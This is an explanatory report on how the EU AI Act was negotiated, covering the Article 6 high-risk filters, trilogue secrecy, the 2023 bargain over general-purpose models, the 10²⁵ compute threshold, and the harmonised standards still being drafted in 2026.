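In January 2024, after the final trilogue, officials brought the recitals into line with the agreed articles. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, then asked Coreper to endorse the text and authorise a letter to Parliament. In such a letter, the Council promises to accept Parliament's first-reading position if it matches the deal, apart from corrections by the institutions' legal translators. Parliament's committees also approve the deal before the full Parliament votes. Members can still propose changes at that stage, but any change would break the deal. For the 2026 amendment, the Council sent its letter on 13 May, six days after the deal, according to the European Parliament.

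### What officials closed and what politicians traded

Officials settled an important part of Article 9 at the technical level. France's wording limited the risks covered to those a provider can reasonably reduce, while Parliament's version had no such limit. A Council of the European Union note of 25 September 2023 shows France's limit already marked green, meaning that officials had agreed on it. Politicians still had to confirm it, but it reached them in a batch of more than 30 articles and was not among the three topics chosen for political debate.

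The same note helps explain why the final Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must address misuse. In the September draft, point (a) covered both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and point (d) required measures against all the risks identified. The negotiators later moved misuse into a separate point (b), and point (d) ended up referring only to point (a). The ambiguity may therefore be an accident of late redrafting, or it could be a concession to the Council.

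Officials put square brackets around any text they could not agree on. In Article 9, they bracketed Parliament's long list of what the article should protect, which included democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The politicians settled the question of what to protect for the whole law at once. According to a Council of the European Union note of January 2024, Article 1 mentions all three, but every later reference to risk covers only health, safety and fundamental rights.

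In the December trilogue, the negotiators mostly traded concessions. Parliament wanted organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, which the Council's mandate did not require. Spain told the ambassadors that some version of this duty was "absolutely necessary" for a deal, and proposed one that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with". The final duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance.

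The Council also kept its exceptions for the police, including the exemption from the two-person rule in Article 14. According to the January note, the Council agreed in return for all these exceptions that data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar legal conditions, would supervise high-risk systems in policing.

### Two filters for the high-risk list

The Commission's proposal made every use listed in Annex III high-risk, and those uses are broad. "Recruitment", for example, covers software that ranks applicants, but it could also cover software that only files their letters. The Council and Parliament both wanted to exempt systems like the letter-filing software, and each wrote its own test for exemption.

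The Council exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. Its recital gave document management and translation for informational purposes as examples, and added that a profile of a person would not typically count as accessory. Providers applied this test themselves, and Article 6 did not require them to tell anyone. The Commission was to define "purely accessory" in an implementing act within a year of the law entering into force.

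Parliament's version made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, or to the environment in the case of critical infrastructure. The provider had to weigh how severe, intense, likely and lasting the harm might be, and how many people it could affect. A provider that found no significant risk had to send the national authority a notification explaining why, which could be a single page. The authority then had three months to object. The provider could start selling in the meantime, but it risked a fine if it had misclassified the system.

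The same system could be exempt under one test and high-risk under the other. The Council's test would probably exempt software that translates an asylum seeker's documents, because an official makes the decision and the software might therefore count as accessory. Parliament's test might not exempt it, because a mistranslated date could make a true account look false, and the person could be deported.

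Since both mandates contained a filter, neither side entered the trilogues defending the automatic rule. In the autumn of 2023, more than 115 civil society groups urged members of Parliament to restore the Commission's wording, as the Balkan Civil Society Development Network reported. They objected that companies profit from understating the risks of their own systems. By then, restoring it would have required both institutions to abandon their adopted positions.

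### The compromise of October 2023

Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* reported that Spain offered governments three options for a working-party meeting on 5 July: Parliament's approach, the Council's approach, or binding criteria that companies would have to apply. Spain then developed the third option into a draft that treated every listed system as high-risk unless its provider assessed that it met one of three conditions.

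In its September note, Spain told the ambassadors that the one remaining difference was that Parliament wanted looser conditions, to give providers more freedom in classifying their systems. This position fits Parliament's mandate, which had let providers argue from the overall level of risk without meeting any fixed condition, but it is surprising because Parliament took the stricter side in many other disputes over the law.

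After the October talks in Strasbourg failed to settle the matter, Parliament's own Legal Service raised objections in a paper of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. Leading members of Parliament kept the filters despite this criticism, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*. According to DLA Piper's summary, critics argued that the exemptions would increase legal uncertainty, contrary to the aim of the law, and should be narrower and more specific. The press called the paper a legal opinion, but Parliament said in reply to an access request that the Legal Service had issued only an informal paper, not a formal opinion (Schmalenberger, 2023, *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*).

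On 24 October the negotiators agreed on what is now Article 6(3). A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". That wording combines Parliament's test with the Council's idea. A system qualifies if it is intended to do any one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
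- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed uses.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before sale, register the system in the EU database, and give authorities the documentation if they ask.

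The October conditions are looser than those in Spain's September draft, which exempted procedural tasks only if they were "of low complexity", limited improvements to an "accessory factor" in a human assessment, and had no exemption for detecting patterns. The result is close to what DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology trade association, had requested six days before the deal, when it asked negotiators to combine Parliament's "significant risk" test with the Council's condition.

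The condition on preparatory tasks is probably the widest, since most software that supports a decision prepares it in some sense. The September draft justified this condition on the grounds that later steps typically lower the risk. This assumes that the person taking those steps will notice errors, and the experiments with radiologists and passport officers give little reason to expect that.

The negotiators let the Commission correct the list. It can add or change conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if that is needed for protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must also publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. These could have addressed much of the complaint about legal uncertainty, but the Commission missed its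 deadline of 2 February 2026, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). It issued a draft on 19 May, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The trilogues removed an exemption from the list of high-risk uses. The Council had exempted small companies' own systems for scoring credit and for pricing life and health insurance. Spain proposed deleting the exemption, arguing that the harm to a person does not depend on the size of the company, and the final Act does not contain it.

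### A sorting program under each version

Suppose the company that sells the CV-screening tool also sells hospitals a simpler program that files each application under the right vacancy and flags any without a copy of a nursing licence. A recruiter is supposed to read every application.

| Version | Is the program high-risk? | What the company must do to claim an exemption | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
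| Proposal, 2021 | Yes | No exemption available | Not applicable |
| General approach, 2022 | Probably not: its output is purely accessory | Nothing under Article 6 | An authority, if it investigates |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Probably not: no significant risk | Send a reasoned notification | An authority, which has three months to object |
| Spain's draft, September 2023 | No: a narrow procedural task of low complexity | Document its reasons and register the program | An authority, through spot checks |
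| Agreement, October 2023 | No: a narrow procedural task | Document its reasons and register the program | An authority, through spot checks |

Now suppose the recruiters are busy and stop opening flagged applications, and the program often fails to recognise foreign licences. Under the Council's test, its output is no longer accessory, because it determines which applications get read. Under Parliament's test, the risk is probably significant. The October conditions depend on what the system is *intended* to do, so the company could argue that its program still performs a narrow procedural task and that the hospital is at fault. An authority could answer that the program materially influences decisions. The text does not make clear which argument is correct.

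The October agreement treats the CV-screening tool more strictly than either mandate did. Because the tool profiles applicants, it is high-risk whatever the company says. The Council's mandate had addressed profiling only in a recital, qualified by the word "typically", and Parliament's would have let the company notify the authority that its tool posed no significant risk.

The Act checks providers less strictly than Parliament's version, which required an authority to review every notification. Under the Act, an authority may never look at a particular exemption. But reviewing every notification within three months might have overwhelmed small authorities, and the registration duty at least lets journalists and competitors see which companies claim the exemption. They cannot see this for police systems, which providers register in a non-public part of the database.

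### How much of a law trilogues write

The four conditions appear in neither mandate, so the negotiators wrote them during the trilogues. New text of this kind is uncommon. *The origins of EU legislation* (Laloux and Delreux, 2021) traced the words of 219 laws adopted between 2012 and 2018 to the stage where each first appeared. Most of the words came from the Commission's proposal, and trilogues added little. The proposal's share was lower when the institutions' opening texts differed more, as they did on much of the AI Act.

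*Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, an earlier conference draft by Laloux and Delreux, covers 278 laws. It compares each final law with the proposal and the two mandates, and gives the average shares.

| Where the words first appeared | Average share of the final law |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 63% |
| Both Parliament's and the Council's mandates | 24% |
| Parliament's mandate only | 6% |
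| Council's mandate only | 3% |
| Trilogues | 4% |

These averages vary widely by committee. The Commission's proposal supplied 81% of the words in laws handled by Parliament's regional development committee, but only 53% in those handled by its employment committee. The proposal's share was also lower when negotiators finished close to the end of a presidency's term. Laloux and Delreux had expected the opposite, because keeping the Commission's wording is the quickest way to finish. They suggest that presidencies push difficult files through before their terms end. Spain fits this pattern, as it concluded the AI Act negotiations about three weeks before its term ended.

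A word count is a poor measure of legal effect. The October agreement kept the Commission's sentence that systems listed in Annex III are high-risk, so the method would attribute that sentence to the proposal. The four conditions that can exempt a listed system take up about 80 words in a law of tens of thousands. The method also ignores very common words, and standard lists of these often include "not" and "only", which can reverse or narrow a legal duty.

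The count leaves out deletions, which may explain why the Council contributes fewer words than Parliament although other researchers find it more influential. Laloux and Delreux point out that the Council is usually closer to the existing law, so it tends to strike out parts of a proposal instead of adding to them. The Council also usually adopts its mandate after Parliament and can copy amendments it likes, which then count as shared text. On the AI Act, the Council adopted its mandate first, so Parliament could respond to a Council text that had been public for six months.

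In 2018 the same two researchers published an index of how far negotiators deviate from their instructions. They cite it and other studies as evidence that compromises generally end up closer to the Council's preferences than to Parliament's. The outcome on Article 6 was more mixed. The "significant risk" test came from Parliament, the concern with a system's role in the decision came from the Council, and the strict rule on profiling went further than either institution's position.

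The way negotiators work together also affects the result. Political scientists have found that frequent personal contact builds trust, which moves talks into smaller, more informal meetings. When politicians leave more to their staff, the talks tend to be more cooperative, more of each side's opening position survives, and the legal drafting improves. Article 9 fits this pattern only in part, because both sides' wording survived but the text on misuse was not well drafted.

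### The dispute over secrecy

The four-column document was not public during the AI Act talks. Spain's notes to the ambassadors carried the Council's "LIMITE" marking, which restricts who may see a document. ClientEarth's *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025), a briefing by an environmental law organisation, argues that this secrecy favours well-connected lobbyists, who obtain the drafts informally while other groups see only the opening positions and the result. The secrecy also makes it hard for voters to find out who gave up what.

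People can request the documents, but the answers often come too late. ClientEarth asked the Council for the dates and agendas of trilogues on packaging waste on 30 January 2024. It received a first reply on 13 March, nine days after the negotiators reached a deal. For the AI Act, Parliament registered Schmalenberger's request for the Legal Service's paper on 26 October 2023, two days after the negotiators settled Article 6.

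The Council defends withholding documents by arguing that governments find it harder to retreat from a position once it is public. The EU's courts have rejected this argument because the public understands that negotiators change their minds. In rulings of 2018 and 2023, they confirmed that four-column documents and working-party papers should be accessible on request. Those rulings settle the legal question, but they do not show that publicity has no effect on bargaining. A minister who has promised voters a ban on facial recognition may well find it harder to trade that ban away in public.

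Laloux and Delreux defend trilogues differently, arguing that if only about 4% of a law first appears there, the negotiators are mostly combining positions that elected politicians and governments have already approved. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that negotiators invent laws in secret, but it is weaker for Article 6, where the decisive conditions were new. Even when all the text comes from the mandates, the negotiators still decide in private which side's wording to keep.

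Approval of the mandates can be rushed, too. According to Silicon Continent's *How Brussels writes so many laws*, rapporteurs present the compromise between Parliament's political groups as the best available, and the full Parliament often has only a couple of weeks to consider it before trilogues begin.

In 2016 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, proposed that the institutions publish the four-column document and an overview of the rows already agreed. ClientEarth reports that they have so far carried out only the proposals on opening positions and final outcomes. Publishing the green rows after each political trilogue would be a modest step, since bargaining over the red rows would stay private. Negotiators might object that they sometimes need to reopen a green row as part of a larger trade. But if the Council had published the table of 25 September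 2023, outside lawyers would have had ten weeks before the final trilogue to question the limit on risk management in Article 9.

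## The 2023 bargain over general-purpose models

The Council's general approach of December 2022 covered general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to decide their requirements later. Parliament wrote requirements into the law itself, in a new Article 28b, and applied them to the underlying model regardless of how customers used it. Negotiators had six months to combine the two texts, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy questioned whether the law should bind model developers at all.

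### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament used the term "foundation model", which it defined as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (quoted in the legal blog Inside Privacy). Under the Council's text, a developer could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) calls this a loophole. Parliament's Article 28b did not allow it. The article also covered open-source models and set no minimum size, so a university laboratory that released a small language model for free would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

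The European Parliament adopted its position on the whole law on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Under Article 28b of the European Parliament's text, the developer of a foundation model had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those it could not remove;
- use only data sets under suitable data governance, which included checking sources for bias;
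- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
- reduce energy use and waste;
- write technical documentation and instructions that let other companies build on the model lawfully;
- run a quality management system and register the model in the EU database.

Developers of generative models had the extra duties of building in safeguards against content that breaks EU law and publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) explains.

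Article 28b dealt with part of the intended-purpose problem, because a developer can look for some flaws without guessing who will use the model. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI knew that more than 60% of websites are in English, so it could expect language biases. But "reasonably foreseeable" risks to democracy or the environment are harder to list for a model with so many possible uses. The standards in the third duty were also vague. In 2023 there was no agreed test for the interpretability or corrigibility of a large model, and a developer would have judged for itself what level was "appropriate".

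### The tiered approach of October

At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested "a two-tier compromise solution" that would treat the most powerful models separately, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). The basic tier would consist of good practices such as documentation and testing, with outside audits as a possible extra.

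The Spanish presidency put a fuller version to the ambassadors on 17 October, in a note of the Council of the European Union. It had three groups:

| Group | How a model or system would enter it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Able to perform a wide range of distinctive tasks | Document training and internal tests; run standard evaluations; inform companies that build on the model and let them test it |
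| Very capable foundation models | Training compute above a threshold, still to be set | The above, plus outside testers, a risk assessment and mitigation system, and regular checks by independent auditors |
| General-purpose systems used at scale | 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | Outside testers; risk assessment and mitigation |

The outside testers would do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. A new AI Office would vet the testers and receive their results. As a last resort, the Office could suspend a model.

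Spain's paper already required much less of ordinary models than Article 28b, dropping the duties to reduce risks and to check training data for bias. For the most capable models it was in some ways stricter, because it made outside testing and audits compulsory, while Article 28b had mentioned independent experts only as one suitable method. The negotiators discussed the approach on 24 October without agreeing on it. Companies objected the same day, including the German developer Aleph Alpha, which had signed the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023).

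Still, Parliament seemed willing to give up equal duties for all models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), a Spanish draft of 5 November kept the tiers and started a new argument over who should define the top one. The Council wanted the Commission to define it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that on 7 November Spain proposed giving the Commission exclusive power to enforce certain duties on models, with access to the models themselves.

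### The three-state paper and the Commission's compromise

Taylor Wessing reports that several governments opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's working party on 9 November. On 10 November, Parliament's team left a technical meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the chance of a deal at 10% at most.

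France, Germany and Italy then asked for codes of conduct with no sanctions at the start, in a joint informal paper described in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. According to TechInformed, the three governments mainly argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, because the risks come from those uses and not from "the technology itself".

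The American government had made the same argument in 2022, and it is no more convincing here when applied to training data and security, which only the developer controls. The paper's other argument, that the EU should not write "un-tested norms" into law, is stronger, given how little anyone knew about measuring the qualities Article 28b listed. But a code without sanctions would have left the testing of those norms to the companies subject to them.

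France had changed sides since May 2022, when it held the Council presidency and drafted direct duties for developers of general-purpose systems. Some political scientists would expect a country to set aside its national position while chairing and return to it afterwards. A simpler possible explanation is that Mistral, the French developer whose concerns France now cited, did not exist in May 2022.

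The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. According to Taylor Wessing, the text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", all developers would provide model cards, and models with systemic risk, initially identified by computing power, would be subject to further duties. Codes of practice would help companies comply. The text did not mention sanctions. Officials discussed it on 21 November, and another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

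In a Council of the European Union note of 28 November, Spain turned the compromise into draft articles that it described as containing "only very limited obligations". Every developer would have to evaluate its model, document it, inform companies that build on it, and respect copyright. A model would count as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Its developer would then also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The draft dropped October's requirements for outside testers and regular audits.

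The three governments got their codes, but as a way for developers to show that they met the law. A developer that refused to follow an approved code had to prove compliance some other way. The draft also let the Commission fine developers, though it left the percentage blank. Most of the softening after October therefore took place inside the Council and the Commission, before the final round of talks with Parliament. The ambassadors approved the new mandate on 1 December, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reported. On the same day Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, still described the Council as divided, and a government that lets a mandate through may still vote against the result.

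### Could three states have blocked the law?

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) set the population shares for votes in 2023 at 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy. Together the three states had 47.07%, far more than the 35% a blocking minority must exceed, but a blocking minority also needs at least four members. If the other 24 states had all voted in favour, the law would have passed, although they represented only 52.93% of the population.

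| States voting against or abstaining | Number | Share of population, 2023 | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 47.07% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47.19% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria | 3 | 30.48% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria, Malta | 4 | 30.60% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria, Poland | 4 | 38.89% | Yes |

Spain therefore needed all 24 remaining states to vote for the law. With the three largest states opposed, even Malta, with 0.12% of the EU's population, could have stopped it by abstaining. A fourth opponent was plausible. In mid-November, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* described the opponents of the tiers as "several" member states, "including" France and Germany. Even with 24 certain votes, a presidency was unlikely to impose an AI law on the EU's three largest economies,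 because the Council usually seeks consensus.

Parliament had a stronger veto, since no text could become law without its majority. Its negotiators could refuse a deal that left general-purpose models to voluntary codes, and they had made that threat believable by walking out on 10 November. But limited time weakened their position, because Spain's Council presidency ended on 31 December and Parliament's elections were in June 2024. If the talks failed, IAPP (2023) expected a delay of at least a year, with a new Parliament, new commissioners and Hungary holding the Council presidency.

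The December deadline was less binding than the April one. Parliament voted on the law 95 days after the December deal. At that pace, Belgium could have concluded the talks as late as about 21 January and still reached the last plenary session of the term, in late April. But Spain would have lost the credit for the agreement, so it had a reason to make concessions to anyone who threatened to block one. Parliament's lead negotiators had a similar reason and said so openly, which gave the other side an incentive to wait for the deadline. "We look at the sixth of December as the last date," Dragoș Tudorache told IAPP in November.

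France, Germany and Italy had less to lose from delay than the others, because without a law their model developers would have stayed free of EU obligations. This gave them leverage, as did being close to having enough votes to block the law. But they had also voted for the general approach and wanted common rules for the rest of the market. Although they got several obligations removed in November, the law still included binding rules for models.

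### From the December session to the vote in February

The final trilogue opened at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December. The first session lasted about 22 hours, until 1 pm the next day, and by its end the negotiators had provisionally agreed on the rules for general-purpose models. They spent most of the remaining time on police use of AI.

While talks continued, Agence Europe reported that the outcome was close to the Commission's compromise, with codes that would complement the rules rather than replace them. After the deal, it wrote that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Both accounts are defensible, because Parliament won on whether the duties would be binding, the question that had nearly ended the talks, but the duties themselves came largely from the text of 28 November.

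Parliament did improve parts of that text. The negotiators lowered the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, which was between what the two sides wanted, according to a Council of the European Union note of January 2024. They also added adversarial testing, or red-teaming, for models with systemic risk. But they narrowed the duty to evaluate from every model to only those above the threshold. The January note does not explain this change. It may have been a concession in return for the lower threshold, which brought more models into the group that developers must evaluate.

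Later in December the three governments declined to endorse the deal because they had not seen the final text, according to Cunningham in *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. Belgium took over the presidency in January and circulated the text on 26 January. On 30 January Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Germany would support the law, after the liberal FDP, a party in the governing coalition, dropped its objections.

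Germany's decision made the law harder to block. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* names France, Italy and Austria among the remaining doubters. Together they held about 30% of the EU's population and would have needed a state the size of Poland to block the law. Two weeks earlier, a single small state might have been enough. The new population figures for 2024, in a decision by the Council of the EU (2023), made no real difference.

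France had considered the threshold too low, as Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) notes. It also gave way, after winning assurances that the Commission would regularly update the threshold and that the rules would take business secrets into account. On 2 February the ambassadors unanimously approved the text, with few late changes and the threshold still at 10²⁵.

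### What Articles 51 to 55 require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) divides general-purpose models into two groups. Article 53 applies to all of them. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to comply with the Act;
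- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Under Articles 51 and 52, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Having 10,000 business users, which would have been a separate trigger under the November version, is now one of the criteria for such designations.

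Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

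Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If they release a model under a free licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information, they do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or other companies, or appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. RCG, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, had asked for this limit during the trilogues. The limit is sensible because testing before release matters most when a model cannot be recalled afterwards.

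### What each side kept and lost

| Point | General approach, 2022 | Article 28b, June 2023 | Mandate draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | General-purpose systems that may have high-risk uses, with exemptions | All foundation models | All general-purpose models; systems with possible high-risk uses | All general-purpose models |
| Reducing risks | As adapted by the Commission | All models | Systemic risks of the top group | Systemic risks of the top group |
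| Evaluation | As adapted by the Commission | All models | All models | Top group, with adversarial testing |
| Bias in training data | As adapted by the Commission | All models must check and mitigate | Describe the data | Describe the data |
| Cybersecurity | As adapted by the Commission | All models | Top group | Top group |
| Incident reports | No specific duty for models | None | Top group | Top group |
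| Copyright | None | Summary, for generative models | Policy and summary, all models | Policy and summary, all models |
| Energy | None | Reduce use | Possible topic for codes | Document use |
| Open source | Covered | Covered | Exemption under discussion | Partly exempt outside the top group |

Parliament lost the most on models below the threshold. Article 53 requires their developers to document them but not to make them safer. For all models, the Act dropped the requirements for interpretability and corrigibility, along with the specific duty to prevent illegal output. It kept documentation requirements and, for models above the threshold, added several obligations that were not in Article 28b, such as incident reporting. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models centrally.

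The Council lost the principle behind Article 4b, that a general-purpose system capable of high-risk uses should meet high-risk requirements. A version of it was still in the draft of 28 November, with an 18-month deadline for the Commission to adapt those requirements. In the final Act, the company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes on the duties. Slovenia had assigned the duties in roughly the same way in 2021, but the final Act also requires the model's developer to supply information.

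Article 28b would have required the developer whose language model serves both a CV-screening tool and a clothing shop to look for bias in the training data and reduce foreseeable discrimination before selling to either customer. Under the Act, if the model is below the threshold, the developer must describe the data and the model's limits, and the maker of the CV tool has to discover for itself that the model penalises career breaks. If the model were above the threshold, the developer would have to deal with systemic risks. An unfair score in one hospital's tool is probably too local to count as one, though the same bias spread through hundreds of products might.

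### The compute threshold

A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For most language models, engineers estimate the total for a training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the model afterwards. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those count. Four invented models show where the line falls:

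| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ (Act)? | Above 10²⁶ (November draft)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| B | 70 billion | 30 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| C | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| D | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A and B are the same size, but B's developer trained it for twice as long. The Act counts cumulative compute, so A would also exceed the threshold if its developer kept training it. The compute used to train B and C would not have triggered the presumption under the mandate of 1 December, before the threshold was reduced tenfold later that month.

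Spain's paper of October 2023 acknowledged the weaknesses of this measure. It described compute as a proxy, used because nobody yet had tools to predict or measure what the most capable models could do. The research behind the measure was recent and covered only large language models. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold, for example when a small model learns from the output of a large one. Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model, so the paper suggested counting a model's users or the high-risk applications built on it.

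The arguments for the threshold are mostly practical. A developer can calculate its compute before training starts, so it knows which duties it will have. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and the developer would have some influence over the result. RCG also argued that a separate top tier would ease worries about the burden on everyone else, since few companies can afford such training runs. The threshold only creates a presumption, which the developer can contest and the Commission can bypass. It is a reasonable way to decide whom to examine first, but it would be a poor measure of danger if authorities treated every model below it as safe.

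The threshold also becomes outdated as models improve. In October 2023, Spain wanted to cover the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises as developers build better ones. By late 2026, a model just above 10²⁵ may be well behind the leaders, and its developer has a better argument for an exception than it would have had in 2024. If the largest training runs started at the threshold and grew fourfold every year, they would be 64 times its size after three years.

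Whether the Commission should raise the threshold in response depends on what the duties are for. If they are meant to monitor the newest models for unknown abilities, the threshold should keep pace with the most advanced models, as France wanted. If they are meant to limit the harm a model can do, raising the threshold would exempt models from testing even though their risks had not changed. A model that could help someone attack a power grid in 2025 can still do so after better models appear. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary through delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can veto. Spain's November draft had used implementing acts, which would have left Parliament without a vote.

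Enforcement has only just begun. The rules for models have applied since August 2025, but the December deal ruled out fines for the first year, so the Commission could not impose any before August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

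## What lawmakers left to standards and codes of practice

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, but does not specify which tests to run or who should run them. Article 9 requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, but gives no measure of acceptability. Lawmakers left such questions to technical standards for high-risk systems and to a code of practice for general-purpose models.

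### Why negotiators postpone detail

In mid-November 2023, three weeks before the last trilogue, Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei suggested saving time by leaving some details out of the text and letting the new AI Office develop them later, according to IAPP. Benifei was talking about enforcement, but the reasoning applies to almost any provision, because each detail in a draft gives the other side something to dispute. A word like "acceptable" is easier to agree on because each side can hope that the later text will favour its own reading.

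Deadlines explain only part of this delegation. EU product laws have left technical detail to standards since 1985, and the Commission adopted that model for the AI Act in April 2021, long before time was short. Two months later CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that the EU recognises as standard-setters, formed a joint committee on AI. The Commission sent them its first request in May 2023, a month before Parliament voted on its position, according to CEN and CENELEC's slides for the Council. The code of practice resulted more from the bargaining with France, Germany and Italy in November 2023.

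### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. CEN and CENELEC write it and the Commission reviews it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The FAQ also lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

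National standards bodies appoint the experts on the joint committee, JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. A draft passes if enough national members vote for it and they represent enough of the population, much like a law in the Council.

Outsiders can't easily find out who the experts work for. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who was investigating a complaint about the process, that it holds no list of their affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission pointed to a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the respondents. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants replied.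 If the other 49 all worked for companies, these groups' share of all participants could be as low as 38%. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with companies as clients.

The standards are late. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026. In January 2026 the draft on quality management failed its first vote, falling short on both the number of members in favour and the population they represent, and drew 1,288 comments. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had already set out an exceptional procedure to save time. A draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee leaves the comments for the next version.

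The table shows where three of the standards stood in late 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the dates for the first. For the other two, the German enquiry dates come from two notices by DIN, the German standards body, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the forecast comes from iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*.

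| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Adopted 12 July; presumption of conformity since 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft; German enquiry closed 11 November; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
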